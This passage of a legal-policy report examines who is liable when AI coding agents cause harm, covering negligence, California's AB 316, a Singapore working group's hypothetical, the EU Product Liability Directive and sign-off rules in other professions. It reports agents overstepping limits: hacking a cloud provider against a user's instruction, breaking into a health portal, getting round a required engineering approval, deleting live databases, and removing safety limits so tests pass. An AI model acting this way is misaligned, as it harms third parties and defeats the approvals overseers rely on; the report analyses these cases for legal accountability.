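| Review before release | Nobody looked at a change that could obviously hurt people | A competent reviewer would have missed the fault too |

The last reply is that, even if there was carelessness, it made no difference to the outcome, and a victim who can't rebut this normally loses. Missing backups are easier to connect to the harm, because a victim usually has to show only that a usable copy would have restored the data, not why the agent deleted the original.

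This ground also eases the problem of many hands. A victim who relies on vicarious liability has to show that some employee committed a wrong, perhaps the administrator who issued the key or the engineer who approved the script. If the company had no system for limiting keys, the victim can rely on that failure without working out which of them should have noticed it. This ground also limits the advantage a company gains by removing people from the process, because the decision to do without review may itself be careless.

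The same omissions can count against the organisation when it sues. The Taskforce's final statement confirms that a court can reduce damages for harm from AI if the claimant's carelessness contributed to it. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin expect courts to consider whether the user was a business and how far it checked the output. A company that had ignored its vendor's warnings and kept no backups would recover less, even if no contractual cap applied.

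### How careful is careful enough?

Courts have hardly begun to define reasonable care with a coding agent. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce expects industry guidance and expert evidence to provide a "useful yardstick". A court will often need to examine which AI the organisation deployed and tested, whether it took reasonable steps to choose a suitable model, and whether using AI for the task was reasonable at all.

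The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies recommend human oversight, logging, monitoring and least-privilege access (giving an agent only the permissions its task needs) for AI agents, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. This advice isn't law, but an expert witness for a victim could cite it to show that these precautions were well known. A company that gave an agent administrator access to a live database after the advice appeared would need a good reason for doing so.

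Following common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and few tug owners supplied them at the time. The court reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A court could give the same answer to a software company that argued its competitors also merged agents' changes unread. Common practice is also changing, as the share of repositories that merge every agent pull request unreviewed has fallen sharply.

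Courts may also struggle to decide what to compare the agent with. Cheong and colleagues point out that a court can judge a broker or a surgeon by professional norms built up through licensing, malpractice cases and decades of practice. AI agents have no such norms, and benchmark scores rank models without defining acceptable conduct. A comparison with human programmers only partly helps. Cheong and colleagues mention an agent that reset an entire mail server to delete one email, which hardly any human administrator would do. But an agent might catch flaws that a tired engineer would miss.

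If the claim is about the organisation's own negligence, a court can avoid most of this difficulty by asking what a reasonable company would have done when deploying such an agent. That standard depends on the stakes. An hour spent limiting what a key can access is a small burden compared with the loss of every customer's records, but a second reviewer for each spelling correction would be wasteful. The standard may also rise over time. The Taskforce says that professionals could be negligent for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have, so a software company might one day have to explain why no AI reviewer had checked its code.

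English courts already view a victim's evidence generously if the defendant's own breach of duty made the case hard to prove. Mandagere notes that this principle could apply where a professional should have recorded why an AI output seemed reliable but did not. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises clinicians to document why they used a tool, what they asked it and why they agreed with the answer. An engineer approving a risky change could keep a similar note.

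### California rules out one defence

A company that has run an agent carelessly might still argue that the agent made its own decision. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline said the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay about $812.

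California has since barred that argument by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not assert as a defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law applies to the deploying organisation, the tool vendor and the model developer. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) acknowledges that no defendant was known to have used the defence successfully, so the legislature acted pre-emptively.

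The bill's opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, feared that courts would read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. A September 2025 amendment addressed much of that concern. The final text, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

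Maggy Krell, the assemblywoman who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems more accurate. The statute doesn't make a company vicariously liable for its agent or create any new duty. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) notes that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims.

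The statute bars the ticket company from arguing that it is not responsible because the agent acted on its own. The company may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which can sound much the same. Whether this works depends on how generally a court describes the event. The way the agent read "old orders" was perhaps unforeseeable, but anyone could have predicted that an agent with a key to the live database might delete the wrong data.

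Courts have often preferred to describe the foreseeable harm in general terms. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. According to Yao, Lior takes a similar view of AI, treating alignment failures as foreseeable in general even when a particular one is not. The Taskforce is more cautious and accepts that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure difficult to predict.

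Yao objects that general foreseeability helps to establish a duty of care but doesn't determine how to divide fault between the companies. If the ticket company should have expected an agent to sometimes delete the wrong data, the company that built the agent should have expected it too. California's statute allows the ticket company to make that argument.

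## When can the model developer or the tool vendor be held liable?

A ticket company that has had to pay its customers will want to recover the money from the companies behind the agent. Its contracts with them, including any liability caps the vendors wrote in, mostly govern that claim. Customers and others harmed by the software usually have no contract with the tool vendor or the model developer, so they need tort law, where the main claims are negligence and product liability. A product liability claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but she doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

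### A negligence claim, step by step

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 20 members of the legal community, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta, to discuss who is responsible for what AI agents do. The resulting paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), works through a hypothetical case.

Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y. She has told it to check with her before any high-impact action. She asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs her card details, which are in a document stored with a cloud provider, Z, but Z's service is down for maintenance. The agent reasons that Alice is asleep and the class may soon be full, so it hacks into Z's servers. The hack prolongs Z's downtime and exposes other people's documents, and some of those people lose money to identity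 thieves.

The group agreed that carelessness by any of the companies could foreseeably damage Z and the others. It was less sure that Company Y owed them a duty of care, because courts also require proximity, a close enough relationship between the two sides. Y had no dealings with Z's other customers, and a duty to them might amount to a duty to the whole world. One possible reply was that companies like Y intend their products for large-scale use, and that people already expect them to fix security flaws.

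Whether a company breached its duty would depend largely on what it controlled. The model developer could have trained the model to follow instructions, blocked illegal acts and disclosed how often the model fails to ask for confirmation. Company Y could have tested the finished agent for the same faults and given Alice better ways to supervise it. The supplier of the browser tool had a good defence because the tool correctly carried out every click the agent chose. Alice had repeated her safeguard with each new task, and constantly watching a general-purpose agent would be a heavy burden.

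American claimants face a similar difficulty. An essay in Noema argues that AI developers are liable in negligence only if they skip well-established precautions that the claimant can prove would have prevented the injury. On this view, a developer that runs all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail. The essay slightly overstates developers' protection, because a court can find a whole industry's practice careless, as one did with the tugs that had no radios. But the claimant must still identify a better precaution and show that it would have worked, and an outsider rarely knows enough about a model's training to do that.

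Proving causation may be harder still. In Alice's case, the agent's written reasoning shows it considered her instruction and set it aside, which suggests a better-worded prompt wouldn't have helped. But IMDA warns that such text is not always a faithful account of why a model acted. Some members thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to pinpoint a fault in training data. Others thought courts could cope, as they do with other difficult evidence. Herbosch (2025) takes the second view in *Liability for AI Agents* and compares these cases to medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have saved the patient.

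### Foreseeing the harm and foreseeing how it happens

A careless defendant can be liable for a foreseeable type of harm even if nobody could have foreseen how it would happen, as in the case of the boy burned by the exploding lamp. IMDA applies this principle to a company that deploys a trading agent. The company might not expect the agent to steal from other users' accounts, but it would expect that the agent could cause financial losses somehow. On this view, the company is not excused just because the losses came about in an unexpected way.

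The same reasoning applies to a vendor whose agent destroys data in an unexpected way. But a court could describe the type of harm too broadly. If it treats all financial loss as a single type, almost any financial loss is foreseeable.

The group found it arguable that hacking a cloud provider was an abnormal escalation for an assistant that books classes. That argument has weakened since the paper appeared in May 2026. In June an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal after failing to get data elsewhere. One member of the group had already described a real coding agent that needed approval from the head of engineering to release a bug fix. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way around the approval.

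A known pattern of behavior, such as agents bypassing a barrier that stops them from finishing a task, is a better basis for liability than the general possibility of surprises, because a vendor can test for it. Some members concluded that everyone involved in building and using agents should be treated as having foreseen surprises. That goes too far, because it would make every possible harm foreseeable.

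### A stranger's financial loss

Even a careless vendor may owe nothing to someone who has lost only money. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the cable that powered an English factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal, but not the profit on other metal it would have processed during the power cut. Courts worry that without this limit, one careless act could lead to claims from thousands of businesses, for sums nobody could estimate in advance.

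If an agent takes down a booking system, travellers and shops may lose money without suffering injury or property damage. In England and much of the United States, they would usually have no negligence claim against a vendor they had never dealt with. The vendor is more likely to be liable if the agent disables a heater's controls and the house burns down, because the loss then includes property damage.

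France and Singapore have no general bar on recovering purely financial loss, but claimants there must meet other requirements. In Singapore, these include proximity, which was the problem for Alice's victims.

### General-purpose models and autonomous agents

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement on English law distinguishes between general-purpose models and narrow tools. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer is unlikely to owe a duty for harm from uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. The developer of a tool that reads medical scans is more exposed to liability and, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, may owe a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for a radiologist to detect.

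A coding agent is closer to the scan reader, since its vendor knows that customers will use it to change software. A model developer that advertises its model's coding ability can't easily call coding an unforeseeable use either. It has a better argument that a particular setting was unforeseeable, because it might know that customers use its model to write code without knowing that one of them uses it to control hospital equipment.

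The tool vendor may be in the weakest position. A&O Shearman describes companies between the model developer and the customer as the "squeezed middle", because they may have to compensate the customer without being able to recover the money from the model developer.

Greater autonomy increases both companies' exposure to liability. The Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm that an AI causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. This fits the incidents in which agents acted directly on live systems. But the Taskforce's wording, "and/or deployer", leaves open how liability would be divided between the two, and the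 Taskforce accepts that courts may need to develop the law before they can hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems.

The Taskforce suggests that a company is also more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has issued updates to address risks. Replit's separation of test data from live data could be such an update. Treating updates this way seems to penalise companies for addressing risks, but A&O Shearman thinks they will probably fear being sued for not fixing a known risk more than they fear creating a duty.

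The Taskforce compares the developer of a misused general-purpose model to a knife manufacturer, who isn't normally liable for a stabbing. It says it is "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a source of danger by releasing a system without suitable safeguards, but expects such cases to be rare. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because a misused model can do far more damage than a knife. It adds that in *Begum v Maran* (2021) the Court of Appeal let a similar argument proceed against a shipbroker that had sold a ship for scrap, knowing it would probably go to a dangerous yard.

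### When several companies were careless

English law relaxes the but-for test of causation when several parties' breaches contributed to one harm but no single breach was necessary or sufficient for it. According to Mishcon de Reya, it may then be enough that a party materially contributed to the damage, and the Taskforce sees no reason in principle to exclude AI cases.

In the Taskforce's example, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin summarise it, two waste plants, one run by people and one by AI, carelessly discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. But if both discharges were needed to cross the threshold, each passes the but-for test anyway. The principle matters more if there are three plants and the waste from any two would be enough. The pollution would then have crossed the threshold even if one plant had discharged nothing, so no single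 plant passes the test.

Similarly, careless faults in three suppliers' tools might each slow the ticket site, with any two enough to crash it. Under the material contribution test, no supplier could escape liability by arguing that the site would have crashed without its fault. The claimant would still have to show that each supplier it sued was careless and that the supplier's fault played some part in the crash.

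Courts have gone further where science could not prove the cause. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers had developed cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords held that an employer was liable if its breach had materially increased the risk. English courts have not applied this rule outside personal injury, so for now it is of little help to someone who has lost data.

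### Does an engineer's approval break the chain?

Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, asks whether the safety driver or the manufacturer should compensate a person hit by a Tesla on autopilot. The manufacturer can argue that the driver had the last chance to prevent the harm, and a vendor can argue the same about an engineer who approved an agent's faulty change.

A later act by someone else can break the chain of causation between a company's carelessness and the harm. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that, in the knife example, the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain. An approving engineer differs because she is using the product as the vendor intended. Courts usually treat a second person's ordinary carelessness as an additional cause, so the first wrongdoer remains liable too. A vendor whose tool produces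 many changes can also predict that people will approve some without reading them closely.

The vendor's best authority may be *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman fell ill after apparently finding a decomposed snail in her ginger beer. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes consumers a duty of care when it intends its goods to reach them with no reasonable possibility of "intermediate examination". Code review looks like such an examination, and vendors' terms require customers to check the output, so a vendor could argue that it owes no such duty.

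However, the mere chance of an inspection doesn't protect a manufacturer that had no good reason to expect the inspection to reveal the fault. The Taskforce reasons similarly about radiologists, since it makes the developer's duty depend partly on how hard the errors are to detect. So an approval should help the vendor most when the fault was obvious in the changed lines, and much less when the code looked correct but relied on a false assumption about another system. If the vendor's own agent gave the approval, the vendor has no human examination to rely on.

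In an extreme case, an engineer could still break the chain of causation between the vendor's carelessness and the harm. Suppose she sees that a script will delete every customer's live orders and approves it anyway. The vendor could fairly argue that the deletion was her decision. If she had instead glanced at the script for twenty seconds and missed the deletion, her company would probably share the loss with the careless vendor.

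When that company is the claimant, its own carelessness can reduce the damages it receives, but Pinsent Masons quotes the Taskforce's view that this is "never a complete defence".

### Liability without proof of carelessness

In Alice's case, the agent might have hacked Z even though every company took reasonable care. Under negligence law, Z and its customers would then bear their own losses. IMDA's group therefore considered strict liability. The model developer, the system provider and the deployer could all be liable to the victim and then divide the damages according to how much control each had. Alternatively, the law could require one company to pay first and let it recover contributions from the others.

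Members who favored strict liability stressed that victims would no longer have to trace a fault through training, design and deployment. Others worried about open-ended liability, since harm from an agent can spread much further than harm from a faulty appliance. They also feared that users would become careless, and that careful developers would be treated the same as careless ones. The last objection is only partly right, because a careful developer should have fewer accidents to pay for. Possible compromises included limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping damages, and covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent. The paper makes no recommendation.

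Existing law imposes strict liability in some cases. Under *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a landowner whose reservoir burst had to pay for flooding a neighbour's mine. Some members saw a parallel with an agent that escapes control, but others objected to calling AI a dangerous thing. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) explains that American law has a similar doctrine for activities that stay highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Editing a ticket site seems unlikely to meet that test.

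Product liability fits better if a court accepts that software is a product. Software usually isn't a product under England's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which generally applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing this. Singapore's product liability rules don't cover losses from AI.

American courts have traditionally thought of products as physical objects, but a federal judge in Florida departed from that view in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot app, and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, the judge held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The judge also let her argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed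 to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested those rulings.

Under the *Garcia* approach, a complaint that a coding agent deletes databases without asking would be about its design, while a complaint that it wrote a wrong tax formula looks more like one about content. American product liability also generally excludes purely financial loss, so the ruling would help an injured pedestrian more than a shop that lost a day's sales.

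Liability also depends on the type of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, and in the United States the seller is liable for it however careful it was. Proving a design defect usually requires a judgement about whether a reasonable alternative existed, which revives much of the argument about fault. Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would help claimants, but they would still need to find out what was wrong with the data. Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, is less optimistic about existing law and argues that negligence, product liability and contractual limits together distance AI makers from responsibility for the harm AI does.

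In another American case, the vendor itself may be liable as its customers' agent. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening software. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring decisions to it. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claims go forward as a collective action, which other applicants could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software was discriminatory.

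A tool vendor whose product approves changes for its customers could face a similar argument, since it also does a job that the customer's staff used to do. But the *Mobley* ruling relied on discrimination statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, and no comparable statute makes a software vendor liable for an outage.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). None of the incidents described earlier fall under the new rules. A major update could bring an older agent under the new rules, because the Directive can treat a substantially modified product as a new one.

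Software now counts as a product, whether customers install it or use it as an online service. Developers of software, including AI systems, count as manufacturers, so the vendor of a coding agent is one, and so is the ticket company if it offers customers an app. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The maker of a defective component, which could include the model inside a coding agent, is also liable if the component made the whole product defective. When the manufacturer is outside Europe, as many AI companies are, the victim may be able to sue its importer or authorised representative.

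Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data not used professionally. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the old €500 threshold for property damage has gone. Purely financial loss and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves.

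| What happened | Likely position under the Directive |
|---|---|
| An agent deletes the family photos on a user's laptop | She has a claim against the vendor if the agent was defective |
| An agent deletes a company's live database | The company has no claim |
| A faulty change makes a ticket app charge a buyer twice | She has no claim, because her loss is purely financial |
| A heater overheats after an agent-written update and burns its owner | He has a claim against the heater's maker, and perhaps one against the agent's vendor |

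PocketOS and other companies that lose their own data therefore can't claim compensation under the Directive. It mainly protects consumers, and a vendor can't use its contract terms to exclude their claims.

It also makes their claims easier to prove. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form the claimant can understand. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. These rules could matter a lot when the evidence consists of training records and logs that only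 the vendor has.

Vendors can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Reed Smith reports that Germany keeps this defence while Finland will continue to exclude it. A vendor would struggle to use the defence for a kind of mistake that its own documentation warns about.

An engineer's approval protects the vendor less under the Directive than it might in a negligence claim. A manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. The vendor would have to pursue the engineer's company separately for a contribution.

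Member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt these rules in national law, and many were not ready. By late August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia. Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since finished, passing its law on 8 October and publishing it on 27 October. Austria had a ministry draft but no government bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, about three weeks late (Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026)).

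Delay matters because a directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties. Until Spain passes a law implementing the directive, a Spanish consumer can't sue a vendor under the new rules. She can only ask the court to interpret existing Spanish law in line with the directive as far as possible.

### Is the agent part of what it builds?

Suppose the maker of the heater in the table used a coding agent to write the update. The maker is liable for the defective heater, but the Directive doesn't make clear whether the agent's vendor is also liable as the maker of a component. To sue the vendor on that basis, the owner must show that the vendor supplied something that was integrated into the heater or connected with it.

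The vendor would say that the agent is a production tool and not part of the heater, just as a lathe that cuts a brake disc doesn't become part of the car. The code did go into the heater, but under the vendor's terms that code belongs to the customer. The Directive's preamble also says that product liability rules should not apply to the "mere source code" of software, which it treats as information.

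The owner could answer that a human contractor who sold the heater company the same code as a working module would be a component maker. He could add that the vendor was paid for a system that produced the module, and that the code stopped being mere information once it was running in his heater. This argument is reasonable, but the heater company chose the task, tested the result and decided to release it, which makes the company look like the producer of the code and the agent look like its tool.

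The owner could also argue that the agent is itself a defective product. The Directive doesn't require the victim to be the product's user. A defective agent could cause a fire through the code it writes, just as a badly made lathe can cause a car crash by cutting a weak brake disc. But one bad output doesn't prove that the agent was defective, especially if the vendor had told customers to test everything. The owner would have a stronger case with evidence of a recurring fault, such as the agent repeatedly removing temperature limits to make tests pass.

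None of this is necessary when the agent does the damage itself. If it deletes photos from a laptop, the agent is clearly the product, and deleting files it had no reason to touch may count as an obvious malfunction. So a vendor could be liable for a few lost photos but face only an uncertain claim over a house fire. The owner of the house can still sue the heater's maker, so the gap is less serious for him. It becomes serious if the maker is insolvent, or if a cap in the vendor's terms stops the maker from recovering what it paid.

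### The directive that Europe dropped

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover fault-based claims that product liability leaves out. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's behaviour. Businesses could have used it where national law gave them a claim.

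The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the Act mainly sets out what companies must do before and while they supply AI systems. It doesn't give a company like PocketOS a right to compensation, so such a company must still rely on its contract and its country's negligence law.

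## What have sign-off rules in other professions demanded and achieved?

Amazon's reported sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes rests on the assumption that requiring approvals makes software safer. After a faulty change causes harm, the vendor and the victim's lawyer can both cite the engineer's approval, but that doesn't show the assumption is true. Other professions have relied on personal signatures for much longer. Researchers have measured the effects of a few of their rules, and regulators' case files document how others failed.

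### The engineer's seal

In the United States, a licensed professional engineer must sign and seal the structural plans for most large buildings and bridges before construction can start. By sealing them, she asserts that she was in "responsible charge" of the design, which the national council of state licensing boards defines in its model law as direct control and personal supervision of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers, the profession's main association, holds that an engineer who only reviews and corrects drawings after others have finished them was not in responsible charge, because she neither controlled the work nor knows it in enough detail.

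Few approving engineers would meet that standard, because most first see an agent's change as a finished pull request. The colleague who assigned the task and questioned the agent's plan comes closer, but she is the only person GitHub bars from approving the change. GitHub's rule prioritizes independence over knowledge of the work, which is the reverse of the engineering rule.

A builder can't get a permit without sealed plans, so an engineer can hold up a project by refusing to seal them. No rule guarantees her enough time to review the plans, but she can withhold her seal until she has had it. If she seals work she did not supervise, the licensing board can fine her or take away her licence, even if the work causes no harm.

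In the best-known case, an engineering firm approved a design change it had not proposed. The original plans for the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City called for two walkways, one above the other, to hang from the same long steel rods. The company making the steelwork suggested two sets of shorter rods, which were easier to install but roughly doubled the load on the upper walkway's joints. The engineering firm stamped the company's drawings as approved without calculating the new load. In July 1981 the walkways fell and killed 114 people.

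Missouri's licensing board later revoked the licences of Daniel Duncan, who ran the project, and Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural plans. The two men argued that manufacturers customarily designed such joints. In 1988 a state appeals court upheld the board's decision, and Gillum remained responsible for the work even though he had left it to others.

It's hard to say how many collapses the engineer's seal has prevented, because every state has licensed engineers for decades and researchers have no unlicensed state for comparison. A 2015 White House report found that most studies of occupational licensing showed no improvement in quality, although those studies were mostly about occupations other than engineering.

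### Executives who certify the accounts

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign two statements with each quarterly and annual report.

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer each to certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. They must also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and certify that they have evaluated them and told the auditors about any serious weakness. Section 906 requires a shorter statement backed by criminal penalties. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the Act's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison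 and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if she does so wilfully.

These executives have the power to correct or delay a report, but they don't have time to check millions of entries. Many therefore ask managers below them to sign sub-certifications, and rely on those.

That makes it hard to prove what an executive knew. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though all five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud of about $2.7 billion and some testified against him.

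The accounting scholars Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that, after the Act passed in 2002, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but more often raised their reported profits through real business decisions, such as offering discounts to bring sales forward. The Act also tightened the rules for auditors and boards, so we can't credit even the drop in manipulated estimates to the signatures alone.

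### A missed server at Knight Capital

Since 2011, another American rule has required brokers that send orders directly to stock exchanges to have controls against erroneous orders. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that these controls comply with the rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, first enforced the rule after a faulty software deployment at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. These details come from the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

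In July 2012, Knight updated SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and determined when Power Peg should stop, but did not test Power Peg again.

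SMARS ran on eight servers, and Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one server. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required one to.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

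When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. It kept sending new orders to the exchanges, and in about 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, so those servers started running Power Peg as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million, and outside investors had to rescue it within a week.

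Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certification in March. It said only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, whereas he had to certify that the controls themselves complied. The SEC found that this was an unintended drafting error, which he hadn't noticed. A report he had received with sub-certifications from eight senior employees contained a similar error. All of them believed that Knight was complying.

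Better wording would not have helped, because the reviews behind the signatures had never covered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned or how Knight installed new code on it. Earlier, in October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that fault but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

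The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. An automatic stop would have limited it, even if nobody was paying attention. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but exceeding the limit didn't halt trading. Both measures would have cost very little.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013). The order was against the company alone, so it penalized neither the technician nor the chief executive. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it can't have given the company much more reason to be careful.

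### Audit partners who sign their own names

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. Traditionally, the partner in charge signed this opinion in her firm's name, but Britain has required her to sign in her own name for financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008. If she has reservations, she can refuse to give a clean opinion and set them out in a qualified report. She commits a crime if she knowingly or recklessly includes something misleading in her report. Under the Companies Act, being named does not by itself expose her to any new civil liability, so the main change was that her name became visible.

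*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) studied the first year under the British rule. Audited companies had lower abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that rests on unusual accounting judgements and may indicate manipulation. They were also less likely to narrowly meet an earnings target, and more of them received qualified reports. Audit fees rose significantly. Comparisons with similar companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe generally supported the conclusion that audits had improved. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (Liu, 2017) found that financial analysts in Britain had better information after the rule, partly because audits were better.

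The American rule is weaker. Since January 2017, audit firms have had to name the partner on a separate form, which they can file up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in an official filing. The partner still signs the report in the firm's name. The audit regulator first considered requiring a personal signature, and argued that signing would itself make partners more accountable, as it expected certification to do for executives. Audit firms objected that partners already cared about their reputations and that a personal signature would expose them to more lawsuits.

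Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, studied the first months of the American rule. (Li also co-wrote the British study.) A simple comparison with the year before suggested that several measures of audit quality had improved. But quality might have been improving everywhere, so they also calculated a difference in differences:

effect = (change at companies under the new rule) − (change at comparison companies)

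If a measure of quality rose by 5 points at companies under the rule and by 4 points at the others, only 1 point counts as the rule's effect under this method. The main comparison groups were companies that already named their audit partners and companies whose audit reports came out just before the rule took effect. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on eight of nine measures. The exception was that companies under the rule became quicker to include bad news in their profits. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the first group, but not significantly relative to the second.

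The results may differ because British partners sign the report itself, while American partners are only named on a form that few investors may read. Another possible reason is that American partners already faced frequent lawsuits and official inspections, so publishing their names added little. The first explanation can't be complete, because Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, found no substantial change in quality when the Netherlands required partners to sign their own names. Their tests suggested that they would have detected an economically important change.

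The British improvement also came during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious. Comparing British companies with foreign ones reduces that problem but may not remove it. A personal signature may well have improved British audits, but the evidence doesn't justify expecting the same elsewhere.

### The fine for TSB's failed migration

Britain's Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since March 2016. Each senior executive has a written statement of responsibilities, and the regulators can fine or ban her if she fails to take reasonable steps to keep her part of the bank within the rules. An executive whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison.

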